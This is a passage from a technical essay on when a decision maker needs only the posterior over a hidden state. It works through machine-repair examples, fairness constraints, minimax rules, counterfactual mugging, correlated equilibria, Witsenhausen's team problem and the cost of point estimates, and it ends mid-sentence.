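Suppose a warranty refunds 15 of a repair's cost if the gauge showed x2. A repair then costs 5 after x2 and 20 after x1 or x3. Running the machine has an expected loss of 8.24 after both x1 and x2, so the owner should run it after x1 and repair it after x2. This lowers the average loss to about 11.2 per morning. An owner who keeps only the posterior has to treat x1 and x2 alike, and cannot get the average loss below the earlier 12.

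The proof fails at its first line because the loss now depends directly on the observation, so ℓ(a, Y) becomes ℓ(a, Y, x). Including the price of a repair in both the latent state and the outcome fixes this, since x1 and x2 then lead to different posteriors and the rest of the proof goes through. The owner doesn't need the whole reading to distinguish the prices. With 20 readings and two possible prices, one bit in addition to the original posterior would be enough.

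The available actions can also depend on the reading. If the machine's casing locks whenever the gauge shows x2, the owner can't repair the machine that morning. Each action still has the same expected loss after x1 and x2, but repair is only an option after x1. Giving the unavailable action an infinite loss turns this into the previous case. Bäuerle and Rieder (2015) let the permitted actions depend on the visible part of the state in *Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, and their decision rules take both that part and the posterior as inputs.

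### A limit on the number of repairs

Take the earlier case in which the owner has enough spare parts for repairs on only one morning in ten. Let r(x) be the probability of repairing after reading x, and p(x) the posterior probability of wear. A repair saves 55p(x) − 15 compared with running the machine, which is negative when running is better. The owner wants to maximise

Σ_x P(x) r(x) [55p(x) − 15], subject to Σ_x P(x) r(x) ≤ 0.1.

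The limit makes the objective non-separable, but a *Lagrange multiplier* lets the owner choose the action for each reading separately again. It replaces the limit with an imaginary fee λ for each repair. After each reading, it is then best to repair if 55p(x) − 15 is above λ and to run if it is below. Without a fee, the owner would repair after every x3, on 32% of mornings. To meet the limit, the fee has to rise to 12.5, which makes the owner indifferent between repairing and running after x3. Repairing after x3 with probability 0.1/0.32, or about 31%, then uses exactly the available parts. The average loss is 16 − 0.1 × 12.5 = 14.75.

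This rule has the lowest possible total of losses and fees. Its fees are exactly 0.1λ, and those of any other rule within the limit are at most 0.1λ. The other rule therefore can't have lower losses, so this rule is optimal among rules that stay within the limit.

So the best rule still depends on the reading only through the posterior, and the owner doesn't need to enlarge the latent state. The owner does need to know how often each posterior occurs to set λ. Randomising, which was useless before, now helps. Each of the three readings occurs on more than 10% of mornings, so an owner who never randomises can obey the limit only by never repairing, at an average loss of 16.

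*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) uses the general version of this argument, an extension of the Neyman–Pearson lemma from hypothesis testing. The optimal rule compares the benefit of acting with the sum of the linear constraint terms, each weighted by its own multiplier. It acts when the benefit is larger, doesn't act when the benefit is smaller, and may randomise when the two are equal. If the benefit and the constraint terms depend on x only through the posterior, some optimal rule also depends on x only through the posterior.

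### Equal error rates across groups

A constraint can also refer to a feature of the observation unrelated to wear. Suppose the owner looks after equal numbers of machines for two customers, A and B. A's machines have the gauge and B's have the dial from the earlier comparison, which reads low, middle or high. A fifth of each customer's machines are worn. The owner always knows whose machine it is, but this gives no information about breakdowns once the wear is known.

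The cheapest rule is to repair whenever the posterior is 1/2, which happens after x3 for A and after "high" for B. Following it repairs 80% of A's worn machines but only 40% of B's. B complains, and a new contract requires the two percentages to be equal.

The multiplier for this constraint works as a fee of 25 for repairing one of A's worn machines and a credit of 25 for repairing one of B's. The owner should therefore repair A's machines when 55p − 15 > 25p, or p > 1/2, and B's when 55p − 15 > −25p, or p > 3/16.

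| Rule | Repairs after x3 (A, posterior 0.5) | Repairs after middle (B, posterior 0.25) | Repairs after high (B, posterior 0.5) | Worn machines repaired, A and B | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest, no constraint | always | never | always | 80% and 40% | 13.0 |
| Best equal rule | 87.5% of the time | always | always | 70% and 70% | 13.4 |
| Best equal rule using only the posterior over wear | 75% of the time | always | 75% of the time | 60% and 60% | 13.9 |

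Under the best equal rule, the owner treats x3 and "high" differently although both give a posterior of 1/2. The customer's name matters because the constraint depends on it.

The result holds again once the latent state includes the customer. Hardt, Price and Srebro prove this in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) for decisions about people in protected groups, such as loan applicants. Someone who knows only an applicant's group and probability of repaying can imitate any rule that satisfies the constraint, however much detail the rule uses. They draw an imaginary applicant at random from those with the same group and probability, then apply the rule to that applicant. The joint distribution of outcome, group and decision stays the same, so the imitation has the same expected loss and meets the same constraints on that distribution. The imaginary applicant plays the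 same role as the invented reading in the warning-light example. The limit on repairs in that example was harmless for the same reason, since it constrained only how often the owner repairs.

The imitation sometimes has to randomise. Hardt and colleagues consider two requirements. *Equal opportunity* means that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in each group, and one fixed threshold per group is enough when the scores vary continuously. *Equalized odds* means that people who would default also have the same chance of a loan in each group, and it may require choosing at random between two thresholds within a group.

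Zeng and colleagues calculate the thresholds for several such requirements. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the unconstrained threshold is 1/2. Requiring similar rates of positive decisions in both groups changes it to 1/2 + t/(2p₁) in one group and 1/2 − t/(2p₀) in the other, where p₁ and p₀ are the groups' shares of the population and t depends on the allowed disparity. They also prove that each further reduction in disparity lowers accuracy by at least as much as the one before.

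### Minimising entropy

Conant and Ashby's regulator minimises the entropy of the outcome, which is not an expected loss. Suppose two readings are equally common, and after either one the regulator can turn a lamp red or green with certainty. Given one reading, either colour gives zero entropy. But the overall entropy is zero if the lamp turns the same colour after both readings, and one bit if the colours differ. The best colour after one reading therefore depends on the colour after the other, so the objective doesn't split into one term per reading. For this reason, Wentworth's proof that a regulator needs only the posterior is limited to regulators that maximise expected utility. He wrote in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that he was unsure whether the result holds for minimum entropy.

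*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) shows that the conclusion still holds. The proof uses the concavity of entropy. Take two readings with the same posterior and a combined probability w, and suppose the regulator takes action a on a share q of these occasions and action b on the rest. Because the posterior is the same, the outcome distribution depends only on q and not on which reading goes with which action:

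P(y) = R(y) + w [q P_a(y) + (1 − q) P_b(y)].

Here R(y) is the contribution of all other readings, and P_a and P_b are the outcome distributions under the two actions at that posterior. As q goes from 0 to 1, P(y) moves along a line segment. A concave function on a segment is lowest at one of the ends, where the regulator takes the same action after both readings. That end is strictly better than any mixture if P_a and P_b differ, and if they are the same, using both actions has no benefit.

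Under minimum entropy, one step of the proof thus fails, but the result still holds with the same latent state. However, the regulator's best action can't be worked out from one posterior alone, because it also depends on what the regulator does at the others.

### Risk aversion over time

Risk aversion doesn't change the result for a single decision, because an owner who especially dislikes large losses can replace the loss ℓ with an increasing function U(ℓ) and use the same proof. Over several months, however, U applies to the total cost, and U of the total is generally not the sum of U over the monthly costs. The sequential proof then fails at the step that treats money already spent as a constant that no later action can affect.

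Suppose one month is left and the owner wants to keep the total cost from exceeding 110. If they have spent 20 so far, they should repair the machine, which brings the total to 40, because a breakdown would bring it to 120. If they have spent 100, a repair would take them over the limit, so their only chance is to run the machine without repairing it. The best decision can therefore differ even when the owner's belief about wear is the same.

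In the monthly example, the owner hears about breakdowns only at the end, so the amount spent is hidden too. This amount is also correlated with wear, because a worn machine is more likely to have broken down already. Bäuerle and Rieder prove that the decision maker then needs the joint posterior over the hidden state and the accumulated cost.

The owner needs the joint posterior over wear and past cost, because the two separate posteriors don't always determine the best decision. Suppose the owner wants to minimise the expected square of the total cost, and a repair costs 40. The probability of wear is 0.2, and so is the probability that the machine has already had one breakdown, costing 100. If the two are independent, the expected square is 4,240 for running and 5,200 for repairing, so the owner should run the machine. If the worn machines are exactly the ones that broke down, the expected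 square is 6,000 for running and still 5,200 for repairing, so the owner should repair it.

Adding the accumulated cost to the latent state repairs the result, but makes the posterior larger. Bäuerle and Rieder identify two easier cases. If costs don't depend on the hidden state, the decision maker knows the running total and needs only that and the ordinary belief. The other case is exponential utility, where

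e^{γ(S + c)} = e^{γS} e^{γc}

for past cost S, future cost c and a constant γ that measures risk aversion. The past then enters only as a weight on each hidden state, so the decision maker needs one number per state, which is the belief in that state multiplied by the expected value of e^{γS} if that state is the true one.

### Guarding against the worst case

An owner who distrusts every prior may prefer a *minimax* rule, which makes the worst case as good as possible. Someone who knows the machine's condition has an expected loss of 20 if it is worn and 5 if it is sound. A rule's excess loss is its expected loss in each condition minus that amount.

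| Rule | Excess loss if worn | Excess loss if sound | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair after x3 | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| Repair after x2 and x3 | 5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Always repair | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Repair after x3, and a quarter of the time after x1 or x2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The owner can't find the minimax rule one reading at a time, because the maximum over states is not an average with fixed weights. But the rule can be found from the *least favourable prior*, the one that makes the lowest achievable average excess loss as high as possible. Under this prior, 60% of machines are worn and the lowest average excess loss is 6, so no rule can keep both columns below 6. The posterior after x1 or x2 is then 3/11, where running and repairing tie. The minimax rule is a Bayes rule for this prior with a particular way of breaking the tie.

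The owner can therefore follow the minimax rule using only the posterior and a random device. Without one, the reading becomes useful again, because the owner can use the difference between x1 and x2 in place of the device, even though it carries no information about wear. The best rule that treats x1 and x2 alike without randomising has a worst case of 8, while repairing after x2 but not x1 lowers it to 7.5.

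Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, study agents who, like Lim's decision makers, guard against the worst of a set of probability distributions. They prove that when there are finitely many observations, outcomes and actions, the minimax rule chosen in advance is always optimal against some mixture of distributions from the set. These agents may want to change their plans after an observation because their objective is not separable.

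In Grünwald and Halpern's example, an agent predicts whether Y is 0 or 1 and loses 1 if it is wrong. It knows that Y is 1 with probability 2/3 but not how Y is related to an observation X. Before seeing X, its best plan is to predict 1 whatever X is, with an expected loss of 1/3. After seeing X, it updates every distribution consistent with what it knew, and the probability that Y is 1 could now be anything from 0 to 1. Flipping a coin then minimizes the worst-case expected loss, which is 1/2. This happens for every value of X, so the agent can foresee that it will change its plan and expect a higher loss. An agent with a single prior can never foresee free information having this effect.

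Grünwald and Halpern explain the conflict by imagining that the agent plays against a bookie who picks the distribution. If the bookie has to pick before anyone sees X, the agent should stick to the plan. If the bookie picks afterwards, the agent should flip the coin. The two recommendations agree when the set is *rectangular*, which means that it contains every way of combining a distribution of X from the set with conditional distributions from the set, one for each value of X. The set in the example is not rectangular. It allows Y to be certainly 0 after either value of X, but not after both, because then Y would never be 1. Adding the missing combinations would make the agent consistent, but it would discard the only thing the agent knew, the probability of 2/3.

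The agent can't avoid this choice by adding the correct distribution to the latent state. It would then need a prior over the distributions, which it doesn't have.

### When the outcome depends on the whole rule

What happens after one observation can depend on what the decision maker would have done after a different one. In Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a perfectly reliable and honest predictor tosses a fair coin. It asks you for 100 if the coin lands tails. If the coin lands heads, it pays you 10,000, but only if you would have paid the 100 after tails. You first learn about the game when the predictor tells you that the coin landed tails, and you must then decide whether to pay.

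Judged from before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = 4,950,

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After tails, the posterior puts probability 1 on tails. Paying then loses 100 and refusing loses nothing, so the Bayes action is to refuse.

In the original proof, changing the action after one reading didn't affect the terms for the other readings. Here the heads term depends on the action after tails. Adding the prediction to the latent state doesn't solve this problem, because once the coin has landed tails the prediction has no effect on the payoff. The problem goes away if the action is enlarged to a whole rule chosen before the toss. The decision maker then has a single decision with no observation, and paying maximizes ordinary expected value.

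With a small change to the game, the observation can matter even when the posterior is the same. Suppose that after tails the request arrives in a red or a blue envelope with equal probability, and the predictor rewards people who would pay on red, whatever they would do on blue. The posterior probability of tails is 1 after either envelope. Before the coin is tossed, paying only on red has an expected value of ½ × 10,000 − ¼ × 100 = 4,975, compared with 4,950 for paying on both.

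Supporters of updating point out that the decision maker who pays gets nothing in return. *Two Types of Updatelessness* notes that the gain goes to other possible selves, whom the decision maker no longer believes in, and that its size depends entirely on the prior. Commenters on Nesov's post illustrate this dependence on the prior with a rival predictor who gives 10,000 to anyone who would refuse to pay the first one. If the rival appears with probability p and the original with probability 1 − p, a policy of paying is better only when 4,950(1 − p) exceeds 10,000p, which requires p to be below about 33%. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, an agent following either of the two best-known decision theories refuses to pay. Causal decision theory evaluates an action by its effects, and evidential decision theory by what the action is evidence for, and after tails paying has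 no benefit under either theory.

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, recommends paying. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) argues that an agent who chooses the best policy can always copy one who conditions on observations, but not the reverse, so choosing a policy does at least as well. As *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out, the agent must also leave the current observation out of the calculation, because the policy of paying has an expected value of −100 given tails. An updateless agent still learns from observations, since its policy can prescribe different actions after heads and tails, but it compares policies using the prior.

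The argument for updateless choice is stronger in a symmetric version, where the predictor asks for 100 after either result and then pays 10,000 if the person would also have paid after the other one. People who pay gain 9,900 however the coin lands, and people who refuse get nothing. In the original game, half of the people willing to pay lose 100, so the argument for paying has to use the average over both results.

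*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes an equivalent card game, in which a player who shows her card whenever it is low reveals every high card by not showing it. It also notes that updateless reasoning makes sense only if the earlier self could have foreseen every possible situation. People asked for 100 by a predictor they had never heard of had no earlier plan to keep. They have to decide whether to honour a plan they would have made, and the arithmetic, on which both sides agree, doesn't determine the answer.

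A rule can also interact with itself when the decision maker forgets. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes an absent-minded driver who can't tell two motorway exits apart. The payoff is 0 for leaving at the first exit, 4 for leaving at the second, and 1 for driving past both. If the driver continues with probability c at each exit, the expected payoff is 4c(1 − c) + c², which peaks at 4/3 when c = 2/3. A driver who follows this plan and reaches an exit should believe with probability 0.6 that it is the first. Maximising the expected payoff with this belief gives c = 1/3, so the driver wants to abandon the plan without having learned anything unexpected.

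Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that planning and acting involve different considerations but don't conflict. The calculation that gives 1/3 assumes that a change of mind at one exit also changes the choice at the other. If the driver instead treats the choice at the other exit as fixed at c = 2/3, the expected payoff from continuing is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, where 0.6 and 0.4 are the probabilities of being at the first and second exits. Leaving also gives 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, so the driver has no reason to change the plan.

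## Why can a signal matter in a game when it says nothing about the state?

A player in a game has to predict other players' choices, much as the absent-minded driver had to predict their own choice at the other exit. An observation can help with this even if it carries no information about the state that determines the payoffs. Game theorists call a player's private observation a *signal*.

### Recommended moves in Chicken

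In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) uses the payoffs below. The first number in each pair is the first driver's payoff, and higher is better.

| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| First driver swerves | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| First driver goes straight | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

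In a *Nash equilibrium*, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The game of Chicken has three. In two of them, one driver swerves and the other goes straight. In the third, each driver swerves with probability 2/3. Each driver's expected payoff is then 6 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 = 14/3 for swerving and 7 × 2/3 = 14/3 for going straight, so neither can gain by changing strategy.

Suppose a device picks one of the three crash-free outcomes with equal probability and shows each driver only their own move. If a driver sees "straight", the other must have seen "swerve", so obeying gives a payoff of 7 and disobeying gives 6. If a driver sees "swerve", the other is equally likely to have seen either move, so obeying gives an expected payoff of (6 + 2)/2 = 4 and going straight gives (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. Each driver therefore does best to obey as long as the other does, which makes this a *correlated equilibrium*.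 Each driver's average payoff is (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5, compared with 14/3 in the mixed equilibrium.

The payoff table is the same whatever the device picks. The state that sets the payoffs has only one possible value, so neither recommendation changes the posterior over it, yet the two recommendations call for different actions.

The drivers could not do as well with a public lottery over the three Nash equilibria, because their expected payoffs add up to at most 28/3 in any of those equilibria and to 10 with the private recommendations. The recommendations have to stay private because, if both drivers could see both of them, each would want to go straight after "swerve, swerve". If they played the mixed equilibrium in that case and obeyed otherwise, each would average (2 + 7 + 14/3)/3, or about 4.56, instead of 5. Free information would then make both drivers worse off, which cannot happen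 to a single decision maker with one prior.

### Adding the other players' actions to the latent state

The remedy is the same as for the hot room, which is to enlarge the latent state. Let θ be the state that sets the payoffs, b the other players' actions, and u(a, b, θ) the player's payoff. After signal x, the expected payoff of action a is

E[u(a, b, θ) | x] = Σ u(a, b, θ) π(θ, b | x),

where the sum runs over all pairs (θ, b). As before, two signals with the same posterior, now over θ and b, have the same best responses. In Chicken, if the other driver swerves with probability q, swerving pays 2 + 4q and going straight pays 7q. A driver should swerve when q is below 2/3. The recommendation "swerve" puts q at 1/2 and "straight" puts it at 1.

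This derivation holds the other players' strategies fixed and assumes that they move without seeing the player's action. It applies to a best response but establishes less about an equilibrium, where a player may be indifferent between actions. Suppose a driver in the mixed equilibrium privately rolls a die and goes straight on a 5 or a 6. Every roll gives the same posterior over the other driver, and both actions have an expected payoff of 14/3. An owner facing such a tie could take the same action every time without lowering the expected payoff. But if this driver always swerved, the other would learn to go straight, and the driver's payoff would fall to 2. Aumann points out that players randomise in equilibrium only to keep the others from deviating.

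Aumann prefers to interpret the probabilities as other people's ignorance of what a player will do. Each player takes a definite action, and a full description of the world includes everyone's actions. Aumann proves that if all players share one prior over such descriptions, and each always maximises expected payoff given what they know, then their actions form a correlated equilibrium. Whenever a player takes an action, it is the best one given everything they know at the time. It is therefore also the best on average over all the occasions when they take it, so someone who knew only the recommended action would have no reason to deviate.

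The shared prior matters here. In another of Aumann's examples, a zero-sum game, the first player wins 9 if their choices match, and the second wins 9 if they differ. Each also has a safe option. If the first player thinks a match has probability 2/3 and the second thinks it has probability 1/3, both expect to win 3. With a common prior, the only correlated equilibrium is for both to take the safe option, where the first player wins 1 from the second.

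### Beliefs about beliefs

A player needs some basis for a posterior over the other players' actions. Those actions depend on what the other players believe about the state and about everyone else's actions, including the first player's.

Bergemann and Morris (2013), in *Robust Predictions in Games with Incomplete Information*, study a large population in which each player's best action is

aᵢ = r Eᵢ[A] + s Eᵢ[θ] + k,

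where A is the average action and Eᵢ is player i's expectation. If r is zero, this is a single-person problem and the player only needs an estimate of θ. Otherwise the player also has to estimate A. Everyone else uses the same formula, so we can substitute it into itself repeatedly. With k = 0 and r between −1 and 1, the result is

aᵢ = s (Eᵢ[θ] + r Eᵢ[Ē[θ]] + r² Eᵢ[Ē[Ē[θ]]] + …),

where Ē is the average of all the players' expectations. The second term is what the player thinks others think about θ, the third is what the player thinks others think others think, and so on.

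For example, suppose firms set prices with r = s = 1/2, and all initially expect no change in costs. One firm reads a report that raises its estimate of the cost increase to 10. If only this firm has the report, it expects the other firms to keep their prices the same, and it raises its own price by 5. If every firm has read the report and knows that the others have too, it raises its price by 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 10. The firm's posterior over costs is the same in both cases, but the price rise is twice as large when the report is public.

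John Harsanyi described this as an "infinite regress in reciprocal expectation". The *hierarchy of beliefs* has infinitely many levels, so writing it all out looked hopeless. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, replaced it with a single variable for each player, called a *type*. Each type has a probability distribution over the state and the other players' types. Those types also have distributions, so a short list of types determines every level of the hierarchy. Later work by Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir, and by Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel, showed that under mild conditions a single very large type space contains every consistent hierarchy.

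### When the whole hierarchy is not enough

Ely and Pęski (2006) show in *Hierarchies of belief and interim rationalizability* that a player's hierarchy of beliefs about θ does not play the role that the posterior plays for a single decision maker.

In their example, two players each privately see the flip of their own fair coin. The state is +1 if the coins match and −1 if they differ. One coin alone carries no information about the state, so each player thinks the two states are equally likely, knows that the other thinks so too, and so on at every level. This hierarchy of beliefs is the same whether a player sees heads or tails, and it would be the same if there were no coins.

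Each player chooses a, b or c. The safe action c always gives 0. When neither player chooses c, each gets 1 if their letters match in state +1 or differ in state −1, and otherwise each loses 10. A player who chooses a or b also loses 10 if the other chooses c.

Without coins, a player who chooses a or b expects at best ½ × 1 − ½ × 10 = −4.5, so both play c. With coins, each player can choose a after heads and b after tails. The letters then match exactly when the coins do, and both players get 1 every time.

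| Player's coin | Probability of +1 | Probability that the other plays a | Possible pairs of state and other's action, 1/2 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| heads | 1/2 | 1/2 | (+1, a) and (−1, b) |
| tails | 1/2 | 1/2 | (−1, a) and (+1, b) |

The coin changes only the correlation between the state and the other player's action, not the probability of either. The enlarged posterior therefore has to be a joint one, as it did for wear and past cost. In Chicken, by contrast, the device only coordinates the players' moves with each other. A device that ignored the state would be useless here, since any choice of a or b would still lose 4.5 on average.

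Ely and Pęski replace the ordinary hierarchy with one based on what a player would believe about the state after also learning the opponent's information. With the coins, the player would become certain of +1 or −1, with equal probability, whereas without them the player would still assign probability 1/2 to each. A *Δ-hierarchy* starts from the player's beliefs about these conditional beliefs and builds the higher levels on top. An action is *rationalizable* if it is a best response to some conjecture about an opponent who also plays only rationalizable actions. The main theorem is that, for two players, two types have the same rationalizable actions in every game exactly when they have the same Δ-hierarchy. Heads and tails give the same Δ-hierarchy, and all three actions are rationalizable after either.

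Whether ordinary hierarchies are sufficient depends partly on what players may conjecture. *Interim correlated rationalizability* (2007) uses a more permissive definition of rationalizability, in which a player may suspect that the opponent's action is correlated with the state in ways the model omits. Ordinary hierarchies are then sufficient, but the prediction is weaker. In the coin example, the definition permits all three actions even without coins.

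Liu (2009), in *On redundant types and Bayesian formulation of incomplete information*, argues that types with the same hierarchy lead to different predictions only when the players are uncertain about something the analyst left out of the state. Under a mild condition, adding the missing variables to the state gives such types different hierarchies. In the example, adding the coins is enough, because a player who has seen heads and a player who has seen tails have different beliefs about the coins. The owner's latent state was incomplete in the same way when it left out the heat.

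### Comparing information when players react to each other

Blackwell ranked instruments by how well one decision maker could do with them. That ranking does not carry over to games. The drivers, for example, did worse when they saw each other's recommendations. Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games*, therefore compare information by the behaviour it rules out.

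For an analyst who knows the game and some of what the players observe, when the players may observe more, the outcomes that could arise in equilibrium are the *Bayes correlated equilibria*. These are like Aumann's correlated equilibria, except that the recommendations may also depend on the state.

The machine owner's decision problem is a game with one player. If the analyst knows only the prior, the owner's average loss could be anywhere from 8, with a perfect inspection, to 16, with no further information. If the analyst also knows that the owner has the gauge, the average loss must lie between 8 and 12, because an owner with the gauge would not accept a larger one.

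Bergemann and Morris define an order on information structures for many players, called *individual sufficiency*, under which more information always shrinks the set of Bayes correlated equilibria. With one player, it reduces to Blackwell's order, according to their later survey, *Information Design* (2019). The order does not determine whether the players gain from more information, since they might have liked the outcomes that disappear.

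### Teams with different information

The difficulty arises even without a conflict of interest. *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control* (Witsenhausen, 1968) gives an example with two controllers who share one cost.

The first controller sees a number x₀, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and moves it to x₁, with a penalty of k²(x₁ − x₀)². The second sees x₁ plus normal noise with variance 1 and has to guess x₁, with a penalty equal to the squared error. The problem is linear, quadratic and Gaussian, like the heater problem, where a single controller with perfect memory could act on the posterior mean. Here, such a controller would leave x₀ alone, remember it, and incur no penalty.

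The second controller doesn't know x₀, though. With k = 0.1 and σ = 10, the lowest total cost if both controllers use linear rules is 1 − k² = 0.99. They can reach it either by leaving the number almost unchanged and accepting an error from the noise, or by accepting the cost of shrinking it almost to zero so that there is little left to guess.

In Witsenhausen's alternative, the first controller moves every positive number to 10 and every negative number to −10. This costs 2(1 − √(2/π)), or about 0.404. The two values are 20 apart and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, so the second controller can almost always tell which one it is. The total cost therefore stays at about 0.404, less than half the best linear result. Witsenhausen notes that rules with more than two levels do better still.

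Given the first controller's rule, the second controller's best guess is the posterior mean of x₁, as the single-agent result requires. The first controller has no uncertainty about x₀. The problem is hard because the first controller's action also determines how much the second can learn. If either controller uses a linear rule, the other's best reply is linear too. Neither can improve on the best linear pair by changing only its own rule, so both can respond optimally to correct posteriors and still incur a loss of 0.99.

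This doesn't happen in every team of this kind. Bansal and Basar's *Stochastic Teams with Nonclassical Information Revisited* examines a family of problems that includes Witsenhausen's and shows that linear rules are optimal whenever the cost has no term that multiplies the two decisions together. Witsenhausen's cost has such a term, which comes from expanding the squared error (x₁ − guess)².

### A fictitious coordinator

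Suppose two mechanics work at opposite ends of the machine and cannot talk to each other. Both see the gauge, and each also listens for a rattle at their own end. Each rattle occurs with probability 0.8 if the machine is worn and 0.2 if it is sound, independently of everything else given the wear. Each repair costs 20, and one is enough to prevent a breakdown, so a second wastes money.

After x3, a mechanic's posterior probability of wear is 0.8 if there is a rattle and 0.2 if there isn't. A mechanic working alone would therefore repair after a rattle and not otherwise.

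| Rule after x3 | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Neither repairs | 32.5 |
| Each repairs after hearing a rattle | 22.8 |
| The first always repairs, the second never does | 20 |
| The first repairs after hearing a rattle, the second never does | 18 |

The last rule is the best of the 16 possible pairs. The second mechanic should leave the machine alone even at a posterior of 0.8, where the first should repair it. (If they could pool what they heard, the cost would be 16.)

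Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, recover a posterior-based solution by imagining a coordinator who sees only the information that all the controllers share, which here is the gauge reading. For each reading, the coordinator gives each mechanic a *prescription*, a function from "rattle or no rattle" to "repair or run". The mechanics then apply their prescriptions to what they hear.

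The coordinator is a single decision maker, so the earlier result applies, with wear and both sounds as the latent state and a pair of prescriptions as the action. The readings x1 and x2 give the same posterior over that latent state, so the same pair, under which neither mechanic repairs, is optimal after both. The objective again splits by reading, so finding the best plan takes 3 × 16 = 48 evaluations instead of the 64 × 64 = 4,096 needed to try every pair of full rules. In Nayyar and colleagues' example, where every variable has two values, the numbers are 32 and 256.

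The method extends to repeated decisions if the controllers add some of their past observations and actions to a shared memory that nobody forgets. The coordinator then faces a POMDP. Its latent state consists of the physical state and everything the controllers hold privately, and each addition to the shared memory is an observation. Nayyar and colleagues prove that some optimal plan has the form

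action of controller i = g(private information of i, Π),

where Π is the posterior over the coordinator's latent state given the shared memory. The controllers can discard the shared history and keep only Π, but each still needs their private information. No actual coordinator is necessary, because every controller has the shared memory and can work out the same prescriptions.

The controllers have to adopt such rules together. If one controller reacts to details of the shared history that Π leaves out, another may need the same details to predict what the first will do. Nayyar and colleagues point out that, for this reason, the result cannot be derived by fixing the other controllers' rules arbitrarily and improving one controller's rule at a time.

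The coordinator's problem can still be large. A controller with two actions and ten possible private observations has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible prescriptions at each step, and Π must cover everyone's private information as well as the physical state. *Decentralized stochastic control* (2013) presents the method for a subclass of decentralised systems, including those in which controllers learn each other's observations after a delay. The method helps most when the controllers share a lot of information. In Witsenhausen's problem they share none, so the coordinator has no observation to act on and must choose both functions in advance, which is as hard as the original problem.

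## What is lost when the posterior is replaced by a point or an approximation?

Posteriors such as the coordinator's soon become too large to compute or store, so some decision makers act as though the most likely state were certain, and others use an approximate posterior. Their loss depends on the payoffs as well as on the error in the probabilities, so a small error can cause a greater loss than a large one, which may cause none.

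### Acting on the most likely state

Suppose the posterior probability of wear is 0.4 and a repair costs 20. An owner who treats the most likely state, "sound", as certain expects running the machine to cost 5, and lets it run. The true expected cost is 5 + 55 × 0.4 = 27, so the owner should have paid for the repair and loses 7 on average by not doing so.

This owner repairs whenever the probability of wear is above 1/2, at any price between 5 and 60. If a repair costs c, the correct threshold is (c − 5)/55, which equals 1/2 only when c is 32.5. At lower prices the owner repairs too rarely, and at higher prices too often. For example, at a price of 50 and a probability of 0.6, the owner pays 50 to avoid an expected cost of 38.

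Even the best use of the reading leaves the owner worse off than seeing the wear directly. Someone who could see it would pay 20 when the machine is worn and 5 when it is sound, an average of 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 5 = 11. The best decision based on the posterior costs 20, which is 9 more. Meng, Austin and Achim (2026), in *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability*, call this difference "irreducible regret". Using the point estimate instead of the posterior adds a further 7.

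With two actions, irreducible regret is the smaller of their average regrets. Running a worn machine costs 40 more than repairing it, and repairing a sound one costs 15 more than running it. Here the machine is worn with probability 0.4, so the average regret is 0.4 × 40 = 16 for running it and 0.6 × 15 = 9 for repairing it, and the irreducible regret is 9. Irreducible regret is zero if one action is best in every state that remains possible. Meng and colleagues simulated an object with a hidden orientation and asked which of two movements would bring it closer to a goal. In half of the cases, two orientations fitted the observations equally well, but the best movement differed between them in only 27% to 30% of those cases. In the rest, guessing either orientation would have led to the best choice.

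The mean, another common point estimate, is enough in the linear-quadratic problem but not in general. In an example adapted from Meng and colleagues, one action hits a target exactly, and the other misses by one metre to the left or right with equal probability. The expected position is on the target for both, but the expected squared error is 0 for the first and 1 for the second.

### The smallest possible error of a point estimate

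Wang and Zhang calculate how badly any point estimate must do as a forecast of the latent state. They use the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and the truth, written as 1 for the actual state and 0 for the others. Let π be the true posterior after some observation, q any forecast, and e_Z the list with a 1 for the actual state. Then

E‖q − e_Z‖² = ‖q − π‖² + E‖π − e_Z‖².

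The cross term vanishes because the average of e_Z is π. The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, so the first term is the excess error from using q instead of the true posterior.

A point estimate puts probability 1 on a single state c. Its excess error is

‖e_c − π‖² = 1 − 2π(c) + Σ_z π(z)²,

which is lowest when c is the most probable state. Every point estimate therefore has an excess error of at least

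Γ = 1 + Σ_z π(z)² − 2 max_z π(z).

At a wear probability of 0.4, this is 1 + 0.52 − 1.2 = 0.32, which is the difference between the average Brier score of an owner who announces "sound" (0.80) and that of one who announces the posterior (0.48). The bound is zero only when the posterior is certain, and a larger network or more training cannot lower it. Under log loss, the penalty for the point estimate would be infinite.

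This bound concerns forecasts of the state and doesn't directly measure money. If a repair costs 32.5, acting on the most likely state is always optimal, although Γ is still 0.32.

### From an error in probability to a bad decision

Now suppose the owner keeps a probability but estimates it as 0.2 when the true posterior is 0.4. Running the machine then appears to cost 16, so the owner runs it and again loses 7.

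Wang and Zhang bound this kind of regret using the L1 distance between the two distributions,

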